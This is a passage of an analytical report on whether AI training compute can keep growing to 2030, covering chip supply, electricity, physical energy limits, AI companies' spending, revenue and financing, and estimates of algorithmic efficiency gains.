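One training run would occupy 39% of the world's AI chips, or 13% at a time if it lasted three times as long as today's runs. Either is possible, but developers can't repeat this growth after 2030, because a 39% share can grow only another 2.6-fold before it reaches 100%.

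### How the forecasts compare with 2026

World computing capacity has grown faster than *AI in 2030* projected. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, but Epoch AI finds only weak signs of a further slowdown. The total in use grew faster than sales, about threefold in 2025, because it still reflected the earlier surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards that rate.

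By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in autumn 2027, about three years before developers would need that many for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The largest data centres are growing faster still. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a doubling every nine months. The apparent acceleration may not be real, because the newer trend is based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied these within their likely errors, estimated growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, a range that includes the older rate.

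The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. In November 2026, the largest site by power was Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of its computers at about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has more computing power with only 946 MW because its chips are more efficient. A one-gigawatt site was the low end of what Epoch AI had expected by 2030, and companies have built one four years early.

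Colossus 2 has roughly the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could complete a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, eight times as large as Grok 4's. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take it 14 years. If the computing power of the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a single site will have the 20 million H100-equivalents needed for that run around the start of 2029. At the slow end of the range, it will take until the end of that year, barely in time to complete the run in 2030.

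Construction plans and power limits are reasons to expect the slower end. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should be the largest site at the start of 2028, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, below the roughly 5 million that the trend predicts. A site with the equivalent of 20 million H100s would draw about 7 GW, more than Epoch AI thought one campus could get by 2030, so developers would probably have to split the training run among several sites.

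### Three companies' share of the world's chips

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about another third but used much of it for cloud customers and social media recommendations. The three companies could therefore increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold each year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

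This can't last. If the three companies start with 25% and grow fourfold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, their share increases by a factor of 4/2.5 = 1.6 each year:

| End of year | Share if world supply grows 2.5-fold | Share if world supply grows threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25% | 25% |
| 2026 | 40% | 33% |
| 2027 | 64% | 44% |
| 2028 | 102% | 59% |
| 2029 | – | 79% |
| 2030 | – | 105% |

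In general:

years until the share reaches 100% = log(1 / starting share) / log(company growth / world growth)

If the three companies start with 25% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, they would be using the entire supply after 2.9 years. After that, they could grow no faster than the supply. A hundredfold increase in compute, about the size of the jump between GPT generations, would then take five years instead of 3.3.

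The slowdown would probably come sooner, because other users won't give up all their chips. If they keep half, the three companies can only double their share, which takes about 18 months at these rates. Deals among the three, such as Anthropic's 2026 agreement to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, don't change their combined share.

Developers could also keep making training runs larger for a while after growth in their total compute slows, by giving each run a larger share of their chips. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so a run using 2.5% of the world's compute would have taken about a fifth of OpenAI's. The company could make a run about five times as large by using all its chips, but it would have to stop serving customers and running other experiments, and it could not raise the share any further.

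Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when the companies can no longer sustain fourfold growth. Chips would keep improving, and even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years. But returning to fourfold growth would require total spending on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

### Waiting for the grid

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. A gas power station costs $900–2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon emissions, while H100 chips cost about $17,000 per kilowatt they use. Epoch AI estimated that paying for new power stations and fuel would add only about 20% to the cost of the hardware. This could rise to 40% by 2030, because the price of computing falls faster than the energy it uses.

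The bigger problem is time. Companies can build an AI data centre on empty land in under two years, and a gas or solar plant about as quickly. But a transformer can take two years to arrive, new power stations in the US have recently waited about five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line typically takes ten years to plan and build. A line that a utility starts planning in 2026 is unlikely to carry power before the mid-2030s, however much a developer offers to pay.

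Developers have responded by bypassing the grid. xAI ran the first Colossus on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that companies were still proposing new sites at a record pace in the first half of 2026, and that the largest of these would generate all their own electricity. Bypassing the grid can still cause disputes. When Amazon sought 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that the company would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

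A few gigawatts for one record training run therefore seem achievable by 2030. It would be much harder to supply enough electricity for the world's total compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power demand of the AI chips it tracks at over 10 GW, before cooling and other equipment. Five years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply their computing power by almost 100. If efficiency keeps improving 1.28-fold a year, the long-run average, the chips would then need:

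10 GW × 2.5⁵ / 1.28⁵ ≈ 280 GW

*AI in 2030* assumes that efficiency improves faster, which would lower the result to about 160 GW. For comparison, the United States added 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. The AI industry would need a similar amount in half the time, though it could spread the construction over many countries. Of the limits discussed here, electricity therefore looks the most likely to slow the growth of total compute before 2030.

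### The least energy a computation can use

People can build more power stations and memory factories, but they can't change Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow that uncertainty to vanish, so it has to leave the chip as heat. The amount of heat depends only on the temperature T and a constant of nature, k. At room temperature, it is:

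k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

Forethought estimates that chips can still become about three million times more energy-efficient, starting from 10¹³ operations per joule. That starting point fits only the shortest number formats. At 16 bits, Nvidia's B200 performs about 2 × 10¹² operations per joule. The physical limit is also lower for longer numbers, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers means combining 256 pairs of bits. If each combination erases one bit, the room for improvement at 16 bits is about 600,000-fold, so the choice of format makes little difference to Forethought's conclusion that about six tenfold improvements remain.

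Ordinary circuits would become unreliable well before they reached Landauer's limit. Heat makes electrons move at random, and a switch that uses energy E will flip by accident with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). Limiting accidental flips to one in 10²⁰ takes about 46 kT, or 66 times Landauer's limit, which rules out nearly two of the six tenfold steps. Neural networks can tolerate some errors, so designers of AI chips might accept less reliable switches.

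Landauer's limit might not be final either, because it applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo every step, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Cooling the chips also lowers the limit, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chips saved.

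If chips' efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, each tenfold gain takes about nine years, and reaching Forethought's limit would take some 60 years. That limit does not affect what developers can do by 2030.

The limit on total computing power is closer. If world computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 28 years to use up the eleven tenfold increases that Forethought allows for hardware.

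Growth would probably slow long before then, because part of the room for growth comes from AI taking a larger share of the world's electricity. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.28-fold, AI's electricity use almost doubles every year, so it would take only about seven years to reach the hundredfold increase that Forethought considered possible. After that, computing power could grow only as fast as efficiency and the world's electricity supply allowed. Even if that supply grew 10% a year, computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year and take more than 13 years to increase a hundredfold.

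## How much money can be spent

A company can double its budget far more easily than it can double the electricity supply, but only while someone is willing to provide the money. Since 2018, researchers have been predicting that AI developers would soon reach the limit of what anyone would pay.

### Two forecasts and what happened

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford the growth in compute that OpenAI had just reported. According to OpenAI, the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing almost elevenfold a year. The price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which he thought had cost about $10 million. He set the spending ceiling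 at $20 billion for a company, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and at $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project.

years until the ceiling = log₁₀(ceiling / present cost) × years per tenfold rise

This gives 3.7–4.6 years for companies, which means 2022 or early 2023, and 5–6 years for the government. Specialised chips that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. (In one step Carey confused years per tenfold rise with tenfold rises per year. Correcting this brings the dates forward by three to six months.)

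Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At Google's cloud prices, a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost about $450 million. With a doubling every 3.4 months, the cost would then pass some famous projects:

| Comparison | Cost | Date the trend passes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
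| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, scaled to today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | over $20 trillion | June 2026 |

Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for 2020. OpenAI put the cost of GPT-4 at $100 million, but the trend line had reached about $9 billion by the model's release in March 2023. Grok 4 would cost roughly $700 million at the chip prices used earlier for GPT-3. The trend line predicted a model of about Grok 4's size for September 2022, almost three years before xAI trained it.

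Both forecasts were therefore right that elevenfold growth couldn't last. The mistake was to assume that progress would then have to come mainly from something other than scale. Lohn and Musser expected it to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Instead, growth in training compute slowed to four- or fivefold a year, which is much easier to afford but still means at least a thousandfold increase in five years. CSET's *AI and Compute* also said, less prominently, that growth would "probably slow rather than end abruptly", and that remark has held up better than the headline claim.

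Carey's ceiling has also risen. He based it on 2018 research budgets, but Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. If the cost of the largest training run tripled each year from Grok 4's $700 million, it would reach about $20 billion in 2028 and about $200 billion in 2030.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and about threefold a year at OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

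Both companies mostly rent their computers, so much of the construction money comes from larger firms. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending (money for lasting assets such as buildings and chips) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. In June, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) put the largest US technology companies' spending on computing at about 2% of US GDP. That is twice the share Carey assumed a government could spend on a single experiment, though it covers everything the companies build.

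Revenue is much smaller but has been growing faster. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That figure comes from the company's IPO prospectus. OpenAI publishes less. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August, and that the two companies' combined rate had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion since January.

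The combined figure relies on a press report, based on an unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached $65 billion a year by the end of July. The later filing makes that believable, since $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year. But the two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because when a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue while OpenAI counts only its own share.

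### Reaching a tenth of world output

Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output. The formula used for the three companies' share of the world's chips can also estimate when investment would reach 1% or 10% of world output, if we change the target and use the growth rates of spending and world output.

Suppose "almost 1%" means 0.9% and world output grows 5% a year in money terms. The large technology companies' capital spending had been growing about 70% a year before its growth rate recently rose to 84%.

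| Spending | Yearly growth | Reaches 1% of world output | Reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI investment, about $1 trillion | 70% | around the end of 2026 | 2031 |
| All AI investment, about $1 trillion | 84% | around the end of 2026 | 2030 |
| Anthropic's compute, $40 billion | fourfold | early 2029 | late 2030 |
| OpenAI's compute, $50 billion | threefold | mid-2029 | 2031 |

The rows overlap because the rent Anthropic and OpenAI pay covers computers that also appear in the first two rows. The dates depend only slightly on the starting point. The figure for world output in You and Bye is nearly twice as large, and using it would delay the 10% mark by only about 15 months at 70% growth.

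In 2031, a tenth of world output would be about $14 trillion, or more than 40% of what the US economy produces now. Spending on AI can outgrow the economy only by taking money, workers and materials from other uses, and people will still need food, housing and medical care. Once AI spending stops rising as a share of the economy, it can grow only as fast as the economy. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continued and the economy grew 5% a year, the compute bought each year would grow about 37% annually and take 15 years to increase a hundredfold.

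Spending on AI could keep growing rapidly if the economy itself grew much faster, which Epoch AI thinks would be necessary to sustain fourfold growth in compute. Spending would have to roughly triple every year, and economic output would have to grow at the same rate to keep AI's share of the economy constant.

### Revenue that pays for the next model

Better AI can bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes the AI better still (You and Bye). For this loop to continue without ever more outside money, what customers are willing to pay has to rise at least as fast as the cost.

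Suppose a company earns $2 for every dollar it spends, and each new generation of its models costs ten times as much as the last but earns only eight times as much. Its revenue per dollar of cost then falls from $2 to $1.60, $1.28, $1.02 and $0.82. By the fourth new generation the company is losing money, even though its revenue has grown 4,096-fold.

Anthropic's accounts, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* summarises for the first half of the year, show how the ratio has changed in practice:

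| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.01 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | almost $0.59 |

Anthropic easily met the condition over the year to mid-2026, when its revenue rose 14-fold and its compute spending rose less than fourfold. It didn't meet the condition in the third quarter, when revenue grew 47% from the quarter before but compute spending grew more than 60%, from what was reportedly about $6 billion. An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.

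Part of that loss came from $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. But Nolan reports that the company's adjusted profit margin, which excludes those charges and stock-based pay, also fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic mainly blames compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, and the margin may recover as cheaper capacity arrives.

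The ratio also combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of training new models. The cost of serving customers rises with sales, and only the money left after covering it can pay for training the next model. A company could profit on every answer its models give and still not earn enough for a training run ten times as large.

### A trillion-dollar model

In 2023, steeply rising costs for small gains looked like a good reason to expect spending to slow. OpenAI had published a curve relating compute to the share of programming problems its models solved. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, converted the compute into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and extended the curve:

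| Cost of training | Programs that work |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | 91% |

By this extrapolation, spending 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 cost would cut the failure rate from 26% to 9%. Programmers had already cut it to a record 5.6% by building a system around GPT-4, without a larger model. Lohn took this as a sign that ingenuity could achieve more than spending. He also thought diminishing returns were starting to make developers less interested in larger models, because the gaps between GPT generations had grown from 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

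The pass rate is a poor measure of what a better model is worth, however. Lohn points out that some tasks need every part to be right, so a small improvement in each part can make a large difference to the whole. If a job takes ten programs that succeed or fail independently, raising the pass rate from 74% to 91% raises the chance that all ten work from 5% to 39%. That is an eightfold improvement for 10,000 times the cost, which is still a bad bargain unless the job is very valuable or the model can do it for many customers.

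Developers found such customers. The market for models that can take over whole programming tasks turned out to be much larger than the market for models that can write parts of a program. You and Bye attribute much of the surge in revenue in 2026 to coding agents (models that work through such tasks on their own) becoming good enough around late 2025. They leave open how many more such thresholds remain, and Lohn's curve doesn't show this because it measures success on a fixed set of short problems.

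### Cheaper models and a more expensive frontier

The cost of building the best model rises even as the cost of matching an older one falls. By Ord's figure, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. Chips also become 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same capability gets about four times cheaper annually. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would cost less than $2 million to train three years later, instead of $100 million. If the cost of the largest training run tripled annually, it would rise 27-fold over the same three years.

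Falling costs help customers more reliably than they help the company that trained the model. If competitors can soon offer the same capability for a quarter of the price, the company has to cut its own price or bring out something better. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year at its launch price, usage stays the same and the price falls fourfold each year. Its total revenue over its whole life is then:

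$10 billion / ln 4 ≈ $7.2 billion

Over its lifetime, the model would earn less than one year's revenue at its original price. To keep the loop going, a developer needs usage to grow faster than prices fall, or a steady supply of better models that customers will pay more for.

So far, usage has grown fast enough to outweigh falling prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes total spending as rising despite plummeting unit costs. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper that they spend more on it overall. Anthropic says that lower prices and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% from the previous quarter instead of 47%. Growth was 144% the quarter before, so price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown.

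Larger models also cost more to run. Lohn calculates that under Chinchilla's rule, running costs rise with the square root of training costs, so a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs 10 times as much to run. Customers who don't need the extra capability have little reason to pay for it. In July 2023, people downloaded the smallest of Meta's original Llama models, with 7 billion parameters, 25 times as often as the largest, with 65 billion. Those models were free and many users had limited hardware, so businesses that pay for the best available model may choose differently. But if most work eventually needs only a cheap model, revenue from the most advanced models could stop growing while AI use continues to rise.

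### Whether investors will keep paying

Anthropic's construction plans are a good test of how far developers can spend beyond their income. When the company announced a $50 billion program in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors then agreed to lend nearly $50 billion for the buildout, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

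In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips. It leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the payments to repay its lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the equipment, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors provided the other $4.5 billion without such protection, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt.

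Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The evidence supports this well for loans of tens of billions of dollars, but Anthropic has since made about $895 billion of spending commitments, 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Broadcom's guarantees also concentrate the risk, because if demand for AI fell, the company would have to cover lenders' losses just as it was selling fewer chips.

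Investors have become more cautious since those deals. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. Investors' valuations of Anthropic fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to the wire report *Anthropic IPO filing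 to put AI investment boom to the test*, which doesn't name the investors.

The companies mostly plan to spend more. Alphabet expects a marked increase in 2027, and Microsoft blamed its latest shortfall on late deliveries. Oracle, however, expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall, according to the Taiwanese news report *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* from 聯合新聞網. Among customers, none of the 180 senior technology executives whom PYMNTS surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budgets. Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

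A government could also fund AI training. Epoch AI estimates that a US national project could bring a training run expected around 2030 forward to the end of 2027, while spending a smaller share of GDP each year than NASA did during Apollo. Private companies already spend more than that, so the project's main advantage would be using many companies' chips to train one model.

A slower rise in spending therefore looks more likely than a collapse. Falling share prices show that investors doubt the returns, but don't immediately stop projects that companies have already financed. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough for more than three and a half years of compute at the third-quarter rate. If its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the same money would last about 16 months without customer revenue.

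## How much progress comes from better methods

Better methods get more out of each dollar of compute, so they could make up for slower growth in spending. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic efficiency. They measure it by comparing the training compute needed to reach the same level of performance in different years, and credit any decrease to better methods. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*.

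Estimates of how much progress comes from better methods depend on the level of performance chosen as the target. If the target is easy, early developers could have reached it by adding a little compute, so better methods seem to have mattered little. If the target is hard, they could not have afforded enough compute to reach it with the old methods, so almost all the progress is attributed to the new ones.

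### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a single target. They collected over 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)

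effective tokens = tokens × e^(b × years)

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if actual compute stays the same. The preferred estimate is that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months through better methods, so the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 2.7-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold.

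A rate like this would give a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that nothing in the data directly shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Their regression also has the same problem as BP's records, because methods and compute improved together. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at what models can do instead of how well they predict text. They combined results from 38 tests to put 179 models on one scale, then used this formula:

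capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so:

yearly fall in compute needed = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The range around this estimate is 1 to 50, mainly because k is in the exponent and each family has only four models. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. A lower k means extra compute helps less, so better methods must have contributed more to the same progress.

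The highest estimate, a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall among models from 2023 to 2025, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The study tracks the models that used compute most efficiently, which are often not the most capable ones. When Ho, Denain and colleagues switched to tracking such models, their estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold. MIRI also counts improvements made after pre-training, including reasoning, which can save training compute but makes answers longer.

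Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a small model can learn from text that a larger one has written. The small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger one, so Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained this way.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and arrives at 2.5-fold a year.

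| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Performance measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× | Predicting text |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Combined score on 38 tests |
| MIRI | – | 16–60× | Catching up with an existing result |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Several, pooled |

MIRI's figure is the relevant one for predicting how soon a smaller company can copy a leading model. For progress at the frontier, about threefold is a more cautious assumption, though a true value of twofold or sixfold wouldn't be surprising.

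### Taking the improvements out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions that could explain a 22,000-fold improvement in methods. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed.

The model was a transformer, the design behind GPT and nearly all current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Since then, developers have changed how transformers represent word order, how they rescale numbers between layers and how training adjusts the parameters. Individually, most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than half. Together with the move to the transformer, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlap because two changes may fix the same weakness.

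Gundlach and colleagues then included other researchers' estimates for inventions they hadn't tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts models, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small.

They found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison at several sizes. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. In both designs the avoidable loss fell as a power of compute, but the exponent was 0.093 for transformers and only 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal gives:

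transformer's advantage ∝ compute^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = compute^0.28

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore almost doubles the advantage. The published fits imply roughly these values:

| Compute used by the LSTM (FLOP) | Factor by which a transformer needs less |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 |
| 10¹⁹ | 50 |
| 10²² | 340 |

At the budgets typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer, a 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they included. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,400, within a factor of seven of the 22,000 they set out to explain. Measured logarithmically, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the combined gain, and both help more at larger scale.

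Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated the transformer's advantage at only 7.2-fold, or a fifth of the total gain. That is close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured at the smallest scales. The formula Ho and colleagues used lowered a transformer's loss by the same percentage at every size, so it couldn't represent an advantage that grows with compute.

Within the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. The factor of 352 is much less certain. The largest model had 29 million parameters and the runs ended at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curves about 100,000-fold. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, which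 might do better with the same effort.

### Improvements that need growing compute

Forecasters usually treat methods and compute as separate inputs and multiply them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by two other growth factors, 1.5 and 2.5, to get about elevenfold growth a year, which it rounds down to tenfold.

Multiplying works well enough while compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Suppose developers discover nothing new and keep using an invention whose advantage grows as compute^0.28. If compute grows fourfold a year, measured efficiency rises 1.47-fold a year. If compute only doubles, efficiency rises 1.21-fold, and if compute stops growing, efficiency stops rising too. A forecaster who assumes slower compute growth but leaves the threefold efficiency gain unchanged would then be too optimistic.

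It is hard to say how much too optimistic this is, because the measured rate also depends on the model used as the baseline. Compared with LSTMs, mixture-of-experts transformers appear to improve by about 63% a year as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the same models have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so they show no yearly improvement against that baseline. Developers already use transformers and need methods that improve on them.

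Scale also affects which inventions researchers find. An improvement that helps only large models may look worthless in a small experiment, so a laboratory short of compute could discard it. Scaling also depends on new inventions. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told TIME in November 2024 that developers have to find different innovations with every tenfold increase in scale.

Better training text may be an important exception. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so their experiments couldn't measure the benefit of choosing better text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares changes in models between GPT-2 and the recent open model OLMo 2 with changes in data over about the same period. In 2019, an open dataset might consist of 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, researchers were searching the whole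 web and training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. On what Patel and Han call a naive interpretation, these changes in data account for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

Epoch AI also thinks most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data. If so, the gains would depend less on model size, but they wouldn't necessarily be easier to repeat. Many of the historical web datasets that Gundlach and colleagues discuss are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though one newer dataset reportedly gives a tenfold gain.

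### Does a better method make the curve less steep?

Ord thinks better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result without changing how steeply that requirement rises from one result to the next. He is right about most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Undoing several of the main changes to transformers since 2017 moved the exponent, which measures this steepness, only from 0.093 to 0.089, and switching to an older procedure for adjusting the parameters left it about the same.

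The transformer is a counterexample. Halving the avoidable loss takes 31,000 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.067, but 1,700 times as much with the transformer's exponent of 0.093. (Both multiples are far above the 50 to 90 from the Chinchilla formula, which came from larger models and different text.) So at least one invention, the most valuable in the study, seems to have greatly reduced how much additional compute it takes to lower the loss further.

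We can't tell from historical records how common this is. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried letting the exponents in their formula change, and those versions fit the data about as well as the one they preferred. Either way, the transformer's loss still follows a power law, so steady progress needs exponentially growing compute, as Ord concluded.

### What o1 added

By late 2024 many people thought large improvements were running out. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion and later released as GPT-4.5, had reportedly improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. But that September OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

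Ord compared reinforcement learning with longer reasoning using two graphs of AIME scores that OpenAI published when it announced o1. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out that each covered about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from longer reasoning. It therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement.

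Ord also separated two sources of the gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model. At the same answer length, reinforcement learning had made the model somewhat better, but most of the gain came from the trained model's ability to make good use of answers about 30 times as long. Training costs had risen by perhaps 1%, but every answer at the new level of performance cost 30 times as much. A company that spends more on serving customers than on training has to take that increase into account.

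At first, the move to reasoning still brought a large gain for the resources it used. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that it improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Ordinary progress in methods, at threefold a year, would take about two years to match that.

### Why GPT-5 could be smaller than GPT-4.5

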